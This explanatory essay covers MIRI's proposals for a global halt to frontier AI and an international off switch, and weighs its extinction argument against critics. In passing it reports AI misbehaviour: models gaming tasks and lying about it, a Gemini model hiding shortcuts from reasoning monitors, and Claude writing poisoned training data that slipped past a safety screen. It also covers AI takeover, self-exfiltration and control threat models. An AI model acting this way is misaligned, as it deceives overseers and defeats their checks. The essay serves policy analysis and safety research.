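# MIRI's proposals for a global halt to frontier AI development and an international off switch

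## What MIRI is and how its call for a halt developed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that campaigns for a worldwide stop to the development of ever more capable general-purpose AI. Its staff expect that artificial superintelligence, if anyone builds it with present methods, will most likely kill everyone, and in November 2025 four of them published a draft treaty to prevent that. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. For most of its history, its researchers looked for ways to make such AI safe. MIRI began campaigning for a halt in 2023.

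### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. It consists of numbers called weights or parameters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. Developers set the weights through training. They choose a design and a training procedure (the algorithms), collect an enormous body of text and other data, and run the data through the model on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the weights slightly at each step so that the model's predictions improve. This first stage is called pre-training. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, for instance so that the model follows instructions. Running the finished model, as when a chatbot replies to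 a user, is called inference and does not change the weights.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, a count of arithmetic steps. One H100, the Nvidia chip that MIRI's treaty drafters use as their unit, performs up to 990 trillion of these a second. By 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty. A single H100 at full speed would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand would need twelve days, or a little over three weeks at half speed. At 2025 prices, sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, so training a frontier model is too expensive for hobbyists.

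People who want governments to control AI focus on chips because chips are easier to track than algorithms or data. An algorithm can be written in a paper or memorized, and data can cross a border in seconds. Chips are physical and expensive, and only a few companies produce them. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. A government that can find the chips can estimate how much training their owner can do.

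Scher and colleagues acknowledge, though, that a FLOP count measures the computation used and is only a weak guide to a model's ability. As methods improve, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model. Since OpenAI's o-series of "reasoning" models, developers have also made models more capable by using more computation at inference, which a limit on training does not cover.

### Superintelligence, alignment, off switch and halt

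A MIRI briefing (2024) defined artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that can substantially surpass humans in "all strategically relevant activities", including economic, scientific and military ones. Scher and colleagues define it in nearly the same way, as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at roughly human level in all areas, and MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that the step from AGI to ASI is likely to be quick.

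For legal purposes, MIRI's drafters define superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that ability, the drafters add a presumption that anyone who trains a model beyond the permitted limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. This is difficult because the system's weights are set by training rather than written by a person, so no one can insert a goal into them directly. Researchers can so far read only fragments of what the weights encode.

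The remaining two terms are MIRI's own. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define a halt as a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk. An off switch is the technical, legal and institutional equipment that would let governments impose a halt on demand, including records of where AI chips are, ways of checking what they are doing, and emergency plans for governments and companies. Barnett and Scher think it "should be uncontroversial" that humanity ought to have this ability, even among people who see no need to use it. That seems optimistic, because an effective off switch would put foreign inspectors in data centres well before anyone had agreed to a halt.

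### From alignment research to politics

MIRI was first called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a scholarly history of the field, records its founding mission as building safe advanced AI. But according to a strategy update that MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, published in January 2024, the founders wanted to build advanced AI quickly because they assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky examined this assumption and decided that he was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It spent some years on community building, then began mathematical work on the foundations of rational agency in 2013 and a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed".

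Even then the institute did not turn to governments. Yudkowsky had told people who hoped for a ban on AGI to first win a ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous), since that would be easier. In September 2021 he was still writing that "relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination, we have a technical problem."

Eighteen months later he was asking for that coordination. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture.

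Yudkowsky did not sign. In an article that TIME published the same day, he called the pause better than nothing and said he respected those who had signed, but he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for far too little. The letter focused on "human-competitive" AI, while Yudkowsky worried about what would happen once AI surpassed humans, a point he thought a laboratory might pass without noticing. He guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, and he thought researchers who got it wrong the first time would not live to correct the mistake. He wrote that he would back a six-month moratorium if someone had a plan that needed only that to save the world, but that no such plan existed.

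His own proposal was an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down all the large clusters of GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip AI developers use). They would cap the computation anyone may use to train a model and lower the cap over the years as algorithms grew more efficient. They would also track every GPU sold, make immediate multinational agreements to keep the work from moving abroad, and enforce all this by airstrike if necessary. He considered one exemption, for systems that solve problems in biology and were not trained on text from the internet, but said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters. He added that if the policy began in the United States, China would have to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. In a note two days later, he wrote that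 he did not expect anyone to adopt the proposal.

The article was TIME's most-read page for a week, and its reception helped to change the institute's plans. MIRI's update gives two reasons for the change, which began in 2023. First, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its researchers had expected, which left less time for alignment work to succeed. Most of the researchers took part in a poll that autumn, and their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. Second, the public and politicians were more willing to listen than MIRI had thought possible. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

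MIRI put policy first, communication in support of that policy second, and research third. Its policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If the political will for that was lacking, the next best aim was an off switch, a term MIRI already used in this update. Bourgon thought such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. Yudkowsky has since put it more bluntly: "There is just nothing else left." The same update says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, so MIRI was not rejecting the technology for good. MIRI still does alignment research, but its *Research* page now calls it "a fairly small part" of the work.

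### The Technical Governance Team

Lisa Thiergart, the research manager, dissented in a footnote to that update. She thought MIRI's advantage lay in research, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and decision-makers in the labs would achieve more than appeals to the public. In February 2024 she founded the institute's Technical Governance Team, which does much of the work she had argued for. She has since left.

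The people who continue this work came to treaties from other fields. According to MIRI's biographies, Aaron Scher has a degree in psychology and did independent alignment research, Peter Barnett has a background in quantum optics, and David Abecassis was the lead designer of the video game Teamfight Tactics and later studied competition between the United States and China. They wrote the November 2025 draft with Brian Abeyta. Their backgrounds do not disqualify them, and much of the subject is technical, but their proposals are best read as engineering specifications for an agreement that diplomats would have to rewrite.

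An early paper from the team helps explain the approach of the later ones. It covers evaluations, the tests developers run to find out what a model can do. According to MIRI's summary, current tests can show that a model has at least a certain ability, but they cannot show that it has no more than that, or reliably predict what its successor will do. If that is right, regulators cannot wait for a model to fail a test before stepping in. Limits on computation are crude, but regulators can apply them before the model exists.

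In May 2025 the team published its research agenda, the paper by Barnett and Scher. It compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, lists about 400 research questions, and is written largely for the US national security community. Barnett and Scher favour building an off switch that eventually leads to a halt. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for the claim in its title. The book's online supplement contains a first treaty text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters say that they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law.

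The two publications differ somewhat on the off switch. Barnett and Scher present it as the natural first step. The book's treaty drafters advise against governments first taking steps that only keep the option of a shutdown open, because they think the situation is already out of control. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agenda takes a middle position. It calls a global halt the only sufficient response, but says governments should start with the off switch if politics will not yet allow a halt.

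### From the TIME article to the draft treaty

Much of the 2023 list survives in the November 2025 draft, including the refusal to exempt governments and the willingness to use force as a last resort. Yudkowsky had wanted the large clusters shut down. In the draft's biggest concession, Scher and colleagues would instead gather the chips into monitored facilities and let them keep running existing models, because they were trying to balance what would work with what governments might accept. They acknowledge that a state that still has its chips could break the agreement and quickly start a forbidden training run, whereas if the world dismantled its chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

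The draft also put numbers on the cap on training, prohibiting runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10^22 FLOP. Some publicly available models already exceed the upper limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Companies could keep running such models but could not train new ones on the same scale.

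The draft is stricter on research than the TIME article, in which Yudkowsky proposed to keep lowering the cap as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. If that continues, a falling cap must eventually cover ordinary home computers, which they doubt anyone could monitor and think no one should. They would therefore restrict the research that produces the improvements, though they concede that banning research is "normally a bad idea". The draft is more lenient on narrow applications, explicitly permitting self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and other specialised systems, where in 2023 Yudkowsky reluctantly made an exception only for biology.

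The proposed decision-makers changed twice. In 2023 Yudkowsky imagined a coalition of nuclear powers that could go ahead even if Russia stayed out. The book's supplement has a new international agency under a council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. Two months later, a draft reduced the council to the United States and China, on the grounds that these two countries matter most and that an agreement is easier to adjust when fewer parties must consent. The draft also proposes moving in stages, from shared information to tested inspections to binding limits, whereas Yudkowsky had demanded everything at once.

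MIRI spent much of 2026 presenting these ideas to a wider audience. It issued plain-language summaries of the agenda in April and of the treaty in May. Its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), lists six new papers from the governance team and an opinion piece in The Hill calling on the US government to lead a global halt. In the newsletter, MIRI also welcomed a statement that month from Anthropic, a leading developer, that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. In a later update, MIRI wrote that "the global conversation on AI has begun", citing calls from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown.

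The treaty paper appeared on 15 July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The abstract of that version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), repeats the one from November 2025, including the judgment that the proposal would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". That judgment depends on the date because the proposal lets existing models keep running, on the assumption that none of them is yet dangerous to run. In the original paper, Scher and colleagues write that once someone has trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, or that could take over a substantial part of AI development, limits on training are no longer enough and governments would also need more invasive controls on inference.

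## MIRI's argument that development must stop everywhere

MIRI's case for a worldwide halt has five premises, scattered over its essays, the 2025 book and the treaty paper:

1. Training produces AI systems whose goals nobody can specify or inspect.
2. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would probably wipe out humanity, and nobody would get a second try.
3. Nobody can predict how large a training run must be to produce something dangerous, so the limit has to lie well below that point.
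4. One builder anywhere is enough to cause the catastrophe, so a national pause fails.
5. Leaving the alignment problem to AI systems is a gamble, because early ones may be too weak to solve it or too untrustworthy to rely on.

MIRI uses these premises to support a strong claim and a weaker one. *The Problem* reports that MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments act aggressively and soon. Scher and colleagues also expect developers to fail at alignment, but their treaty paper argues that a halt would be justified even if the chance of extinction were only 10%. Many of the book's best-informed critics reject the strong claim and accept something close to the weaker one, so it matters which of MIRI's conclusions need the strong claim.

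### Whether developers can choose an AI's goals

Training adjusts a model's weights until its behaviour scores well, but many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. MIRI divides the resulting problem into outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that stays safe when a very capable system pursues it as far as it can, and inner alignment, which means getting the system to adopt any chosen goal. MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more basic difficulty, because developers cannot check whether the system has adopted the goal.

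MIRI's favourite illustration is evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, but humans ended up wanting things that used to go along with spreading their genes, rather than wanting to spread them. For example, they like sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects a trained AI to acquire similar stand-ins for the goal its developers intended, and these to diverge from that goal once the AI is capable enough to have new options.

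The philosopher William MacAskill, who regards AI takeover as a serious risk, thinks this analogy gives a layperson the gist of training but is a poor guide to how hard alignment is. He argues that developers try to make models that behave well in new situations, whereas evolution involved no similar effort to make animals pursue genetic fitness in unfamiliar surroundings. Developers can test a model in many environments, including ones designed to trip it up. They can also shape it in finer detail than evolution shaped animals, inspect parts of its workings, and train away any tendency to seek power, which evolution rewarded.

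Defenders of the book answer that it uses evolution only to show that the link between training and goals is complicated. They say the lethal complications are those that appear only after an AI has reflected for a long time or built successors, and that no earlier test would have revealed them. This is a fair reading, but it means the evolution analogy supports less of MIRI's argument. MIRI needs evidence from AI itself to show that developers could not find and fix such faults.

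Clara Collier's review of the book for Asterisk magazine, *More Was Possible* (2025), argues that evidence points the other way. The book cites "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage, as an example of AI growing into something alien. Collier replies that Sydney behaved like a jealous ex-girlfriend, which is not very alien, and that developers have since made such behaviour extremely rare. Today's models learn from human writing, and they tend to misbehave for reasons people can understand, such as flattering users because flattery keeps them coming back. She adds that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion about alien values in 2006, when he still assumed that programmers would write AIs by hand. If so, the way developers now make AI cannot be the main reason for his pessimism.

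MIRI replies that good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals. A tiger trained not to eat its keeper has learned what happens when it tries, but it does not care whether the keeper survives. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved easier problems either. Despite developers' best efforts, users can still talk models into producing forbidden material, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie about it.

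Research from 2026 supports both sides. In May, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Giving advice is very different from facing temptation, so MIRI's view implies that such transfer is unlikely. But when the researchers trained directly on cases like those in the test, the scores improved while the results of separate audits did not, so a company relying on the test alone would have wrongly concluded that its model had improved more broadly.

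In December, Jack Lindsey wrote in an update from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A report by Google in October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, comes closest to confirming one of MIRI's specific warnings. *The Problem* had cautioned that penalising a model's dangerous thoughts might only drive them "underground". Google did something similar when it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. However, the report also found that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage.

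Developers can steer current models, and the steering sometimes carries over further than MIRI's account suggests, but developers cannot yet predict when it will. This inability to predict is enough to support the premise as MIRI states it, but it does not show that every attempt to instil good goals must fail.

### Why MIRI expects extinction and no second try

A system with odd goals is dangerous only if it pursues them, and MIRI argues that any AI able to finish long and difficult projects will, because such work requires both the skill to get around obstacles and the disposition to keep going. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about its opponent but answers every move with another attempt to win. For almost any goal, an AI is more likely to succeed if it controls more resources and nobody switches it off or changes its goal. People could switch it off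 or change its goal, they are using the resources, and they might build a rival superintelligence. MIRI therefore expects a superintelligence to remove people without malice, or to make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of its industry.

MIRI also expects a superintelligence to win a conflict with humanity. As a lower bound on its abilities, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans, which would give them about two centuries of thought every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would still take time, but thinks such minds would find ways to need fewer of them.

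*Book Review*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, objects that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. In a later repost, the reviewer acknowledged a result from Anthropic that is awkward for this objection. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative verdict would get the transcript's author punished. The models gave positive verdicts about 74% of the time. The rate fell to 3% when the researchers said that positive verdicts would bring the punishment. The models seem to have cared about what would happen to the author and not only about the grading, which is a preference about the world, though a kindly one.

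The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus doubts that a superintelligence would be sure to win a conflict, and thinks the book's takeover story depends on too many unlikely steps. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that the AI in the story tries many routes at once and needs only one to work. He adds that Marcus accepts a large chance that humanity would lose, and considers that reason enough not to build a superintelligence.

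The more serious dispute is over whether developers would get a second try. MIRI holds that developers can never rehearse the situation that matters, because an AI that could really take over is in a different position from one in a test, and a clever AI will notice the difference. Collier thinks this argument depends on a fast takeoff, meaning a sharp jump from below human ability to far above it. She argues that researchers will have more than one try if AI improves continuously. Yudkowsky denies that his case needs a fast takeoff, and so does Max Harms of MIRI, who wrote *Contra Collier on IABIED* in reply to her. Mowshowitz notes that the AI in the book's story makes no such jump.

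Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher at Redwood Research, makes a more precise version of the objection in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But superintelligence may arrive after people have spent years working with powerful AI, watching it misbehave and learning from the damage. MIRI has to show that those years would make no difference, and Shlegeris says the book has almost nothing about them.

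Yudkowsky had already answered him in a comment exchange under *The Problem*. He compared AI development to a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn it down. The city's experience with the hatchling has to carry over correctly to the adult the first time, whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow. He then gave a rough numerical example in which two dozen things change between the stage at which failures are survivable and the stage at which they are fatal. Researchers notice early signs of twelve, imagine another six and miss the last six. Those six surprises cause one-third of the researchers' solutions to fail, which is enough to kill everyone.

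Shlegeris agreed that some risk always remains when people move from testing to use, but he did not see why failure would be likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He doubted that two dozen things would change, because machine learning does not normally make many sudden jumps. Another participant asked for examples of the changes, and saw no reason for them to come all at once if progress was gradual. Shlegeris also distinguished the level of ability at which AIs start wanting to take over from the level at which they could succeed, two thresholds he thinks Yudkowsky conflates. If the desire comes much earlier, researchers can study it in systems too weak to do harm, and if it comes much later, they will have help from very capable AIs that are not plotting against them. He considered these arguments plausible and unanswered, but not very robust. Another commenter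 observed that if the safeguards overlap, it might be enough for two-thirds of them to hold.

Yudkowsky's numbers are illustrations of his fear, not measurements. The exchange is still more productive than most, because both men accept that there will be a first time when failure is fatal. They disagree about how much earlier lessons will carry over. The 2026 findings so far suggest that lessons carry over unevenly, but this evidence is only indirect because it comes from weaker models.

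### Why the limit is low and has to be global

The treaty paper sets its limit on training low because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. People may not survive to correct a limit that is too high, whereas one that is too low would lose them some benefits of AI. A fixed limit also allows more capable models as training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, as the drafters assume, a run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2027 would achieve what took 9 × 10^24 in late 2025. A single advance can also bring a large gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

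Collier objects that AI progress has followed fairly predictable scaling laws. These laws forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but there is no comparable law for when a model will be able to engineer a pathogen or run its own research programme. A better objection is that companies had trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025 and none of them caused a catastrophe, which suggests that a cap somewhat above the treaty's would have been safe then. The drafters had to judge how much safety margin to leave, and their choice looks sensible to anyone who takes a 10% risk seriously, even if they don't believe the risk is as high as 90%.

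The case for including every country is that developers outside the halt would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The first estimate now looks too long. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public closed models. Catching up might take somewhat longer during a pause, since followers learn from leaders and would have fewer new models to imitate. But these estimates don't suggest that a national pause could delay superintelligence for decades.

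The companies face the same problem with one another. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, explains his part in the race by saying that it would happen without him. This premise is probably the strongest of the five, and the critics discussed here hardly dispute it. It means that a pause in one country is not enough, though a few extra months for safety work could still be worthwhile.

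### Leaving alignment to AI

Someone who accepts the argument so far might still want only a short halt, or none, if AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in 2023 to pursue this idea and disbanded it ten months later. The idea remains a key focus of Anthropic's alignment researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan might work if companies had worked it out in detail and acted with far more caution than they do today, but they still call it an irresponsible gamble.

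They argue that early human-level systems may not be clever enough to solve alignment for superintelligence quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to create. Whatever their ability, the systems must either share their developers' aims or do honest work without sharing them. Researchers on "AI control" study how to get useful work safely out of systems they do not trust. Scher and colleagues think both approaches are unlikely to succeed, and that developers would struggle to know whether either had. *The Problem* adds that somebody would have to recognise a correct solution among many wrong ones. MIRI thinks too few people can do that and too many have reasons to oversell their own proposals.

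One critic in the comments under that essay was more hopeful. He gave about a 60% chance that AIs would not scheme against their developers until some time after they had surpassed top human experts at nearly everything. He gave about a 35% chance that this would happen, that people would have a decent amount of time, and that the AIs would then successfully take over alignment research. He considered this the single most likely course of events. A plan that works about a third of the time is still a gamble, although he saw other ways to survive as well.

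In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. They let Claude practise against the screen, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly using fiction and role-play. Claude was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it would do this unprompted, but an AI that wanted to corrupt its successor could evidently get past at least one kind of check. However, Kutasov and colleagues found methods that worked on present models, and AI that speeds up research could help people find more.

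MacAskill asks how MIRI can be so confident that all such work will fall short, including work done with AI assistance and with time gained through control measures or deals with misaligned systems. A commenter asked in response why anyone should be confident that it will suffice. Neither question establishes how likely the work is to succeed. MIRI has to answer MacAskill to support its strong claim that all such work will fail, but it can justify caution on the weaker ground that nobody can currently answer the commenter.

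### What surveys say about the risk

The weaker claim needs some reason to think the risk is around 10%. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Of the respondents, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would have an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction.

The survey asked 2,778 researchers about the risk, using several wordings. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), the share who put the risk at 10% or more ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the wording, so the treaty paper uses the lowest figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of the 1,321 people who were asked directly about AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer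 was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. The typical researcher therefore put the risk at half the level assumed in MIRI's argument. The answers are also three years old, and being skilled at building AI doesn't make someone skilled at forecasting its effects on the world.

Newer polls are weaker evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk* asked a similar question of the audience at a public event at Harvard and got a mean answer of 50.5% before the event, but people who attend such events are not typical, and the question was conditional on AI development being unimpeded. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 language models from 33 developers. A model's answer draws on what people have written about the subject, so this result reflects the existing debate more than it provides an independent estimate.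 Both papers still use the 2023 survey as their benchmark for what researchers believe.

Some researchers have become blunter. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several statements. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

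Such figures are hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people mean different things by doom. The treaty paper cites a range of 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who was referring to something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, not specifically to extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, whom MIRI also quotes, has said both 10% within twenty years and more than 50%. Many people close to the work put the risk at 10% or higher, so that figure is reasonable for planning, though it is not a measurement.

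### What a 10% chance would justify

Scher and colleagues compare this risk with those that governments already refuse to accept. They write that regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to an expected 800 million deaths. The figure is 400 million at the survey's median of 5% and 80 million at 1%, so the argument holds even if the estimate is far too high.

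However, an intolerable risk is a reason to adopt whatever lowers it enough with the fewest downsides, and a moratorium is only one candidate. MacAskill pressed this point in the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. He has put the existential risk from AI at 1–10%, below the estimates of Shlegeris and some other researchers who share his general outlook, and wants to try everything that helps, including ways to slow AI down later. He wrote that someone could believe both that the risk is 10% and that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but that he knew of nobody who did. He leaned slightly towards thinking that faster progress now would be good, partly because society would recognise the danger sooner.

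Shlegeris would also support the weaker claim. He thinks that it is unclear whether humanity will survive, that developers should have to show an extremely low probability of extinction, and that they are not on track to do so. He prefers incremental measures to a halt because he expects them to work better. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on these subjects, recommends the book to general readers, although Collier says he is much less certain of its main premise. Bensinger told Shlegeris that MIRI cared far more about agreement on slowing down, monitoring computation and involving governments than about the exact level of risk.

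Much of MIRI's programme therefore depends only on the weaker claim. A 10% risk is enough to justify requiring developers to prove safety, building an off switch, and insisting that any binding limit cover every country able to train a frontier model. It would also justify a halt if less drastic measures could not reduce the risk enough, but MIRI and its critics disagree about whether they could. MIRI needs the strong claim to dismiss those measures in advance.

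The strong claim also matters to governments deciding whether to race. MIRI compares superintelligence to a "global suicide bomb" that kills everyone, including whoever builds it. If that is right, no state gains by building it first. If the chance of extinction were only 10%, a government might prefer to take that risk rather than let a rival win. The treaty would then have to restrain countries that could still gain by breaking it.

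## The four futures MIRI compares, and the case for each

Critics such as MacAskill and Shlegeris accept that the danger is serious but doubt that a halt is the only way to reduce it enough. Barnett and Scher address that doubt in their May 2025 agenda by comparing a halt with three other ways governments might respond to advanced AI. The agenda reflects the views of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, not MIRI as a whole.

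The agenda's roughly 400 research questions range from how many advanced chips Chinese factories can make to how the world could reach a state with no significant yearly risk of extinction. Barnett and Scher star the questions they think matter most, which make up about 40% of the list, including their sub-questions. They also mark the ones that governments or AI companies could answer better than outside researchers. The starred questions include how an off switch would work in detail and how to persuade governments to build one, so the research is meant to inform a plan that nobody has yet drawn up.

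### Four scenarios and four risks

Barnett and Scher favour Off Switch and Halt, in which countries jointly build the means to stop AI development and eventually use them. In the US National Project, the American government takes charge of domestic AI development and races to build superintelligence so that it can control AI everywhere. In Light-Touch, private companies stay in charge of AI development, with little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, the great powers keep one another's AI weak by threatening to sabotage any project that becomes too capable.

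Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for four risks. Loss of control means AI disempowers humanity, probably killing everyone. Misuse means people cause a catastrophe with AI, for example by making biological weapons. War means a great-power conflict over AI. Bad lock-in means harmful conditions become permanent, as under a stable worldwide dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
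|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The halt gets only a middling rating for lock-in, because whoever enforces it needs considerable power over the world's computing. MIRI added in its 2026 summary that the risk of lock-in is greater if one country imposes the halt after winning a race, and fairly low if many countries build the off switch together. Barnett and Scher also say that the halt is hard to implement, delays AI's benefits, and is "not a complete strategy", since it provides time without settling how to use it.

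### Why people who reject a halt might want the switch

Barnett and Scher ask for the off switch first because they see too little political will for a halt. A legitimate authority, such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, could use the switch to stop dangerous AI work everywhere for decades. The stop could vary in length and in the activities it covers. For example, restrictions aimed at terrorists would differ from the response to an AI that had escaped its developers. A first version might work only inside the United States, with a clear chain of command for ordering a company to stop a training run or shut down a deployed model.

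MIRI gives sceptics two reasons to support building the off switch. The equipment could take years to build, so a government that starts only when it wants a halt may start too late. The equipment would also help against dangers other than misaligned AI, including terrorism, the spread of weapons-related capabilities and sudden shifts in the balance of power.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a follow-up paper, gives some support to both reasons. It lists 35 technical measures, from tracking chip shipments to monitoring researchers, and checks which of them each of five plans would need. Two of the plans are the team's own and three come from other people, including the best-known plan for deterrence by sabotage. All five require substantial control over AI chips, and most require limits on who can obtain the most capable models.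 In mid-2025, Barnett and colleagues saw no technological obstacle to 15 of the measures. They thought 12 needed significant effort and the other 8, including chips that securely report their own location, had no working prototypes.

However, Barnett and colleagues chose these plans because each involves halting dangerous AI to some extent. Their comparison shows that people who want different kinds of halt need many of the same tools, but not that people who oppose every kind of halt should want those tools.

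Such a person might reasonably worry about who would control the switch. Barnett and Scher admit that it could be used for authoritarian ends, and they leave open how to protect it from illegitimate power grabs, hackers or a misaligned AI trying to shut down other AI systems. They would reduce the risk with multilateral control and a treaty that binds all its members equally. They also note that a false alarm could do harm, while using the switch too late would be fatal. MIRI plainly hopes the switch will be used, so a sceptic who agrees to build it as a precaution also makes a halt more likely.

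### From emergency to long moratorium

If an emergency triggers the halt, governments must first deal with the emergency, a stage Barnett and Scher call acute risk mitigation. Their example is a misaligned AI that copies itself out of its developer's computers and tries to gain power. Governments and companies would need a plan for shutting it down, including a backup way to switch off data centres. The agenda suggests preparing cheaply in advance, for instance by requiring businesses to check who their customers are. Such an emergency might finally convince governments of the danger, although people interpret evidence about AI very differently. Governments could skip this stage by halting before anything goes wrong.

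A short-term pause of months to years would follow. Barnett and Scher think the United States could start alone if its lead were large enough. That would allow time for negotiations and, because the United States would be giving something up, show other countries that it took the risk seriously. If the lead is small, China has to pause as well. Raschka's December 2026 estimate of a three-month gap suggests that a pause would now need China almost from the start. During the pause, governments would settle what to prohibit, how to inspect and how to respond to violations. They would also need to keep chips and dangerous knowledge from spreading, since the spread of either would make a longer halt harder.

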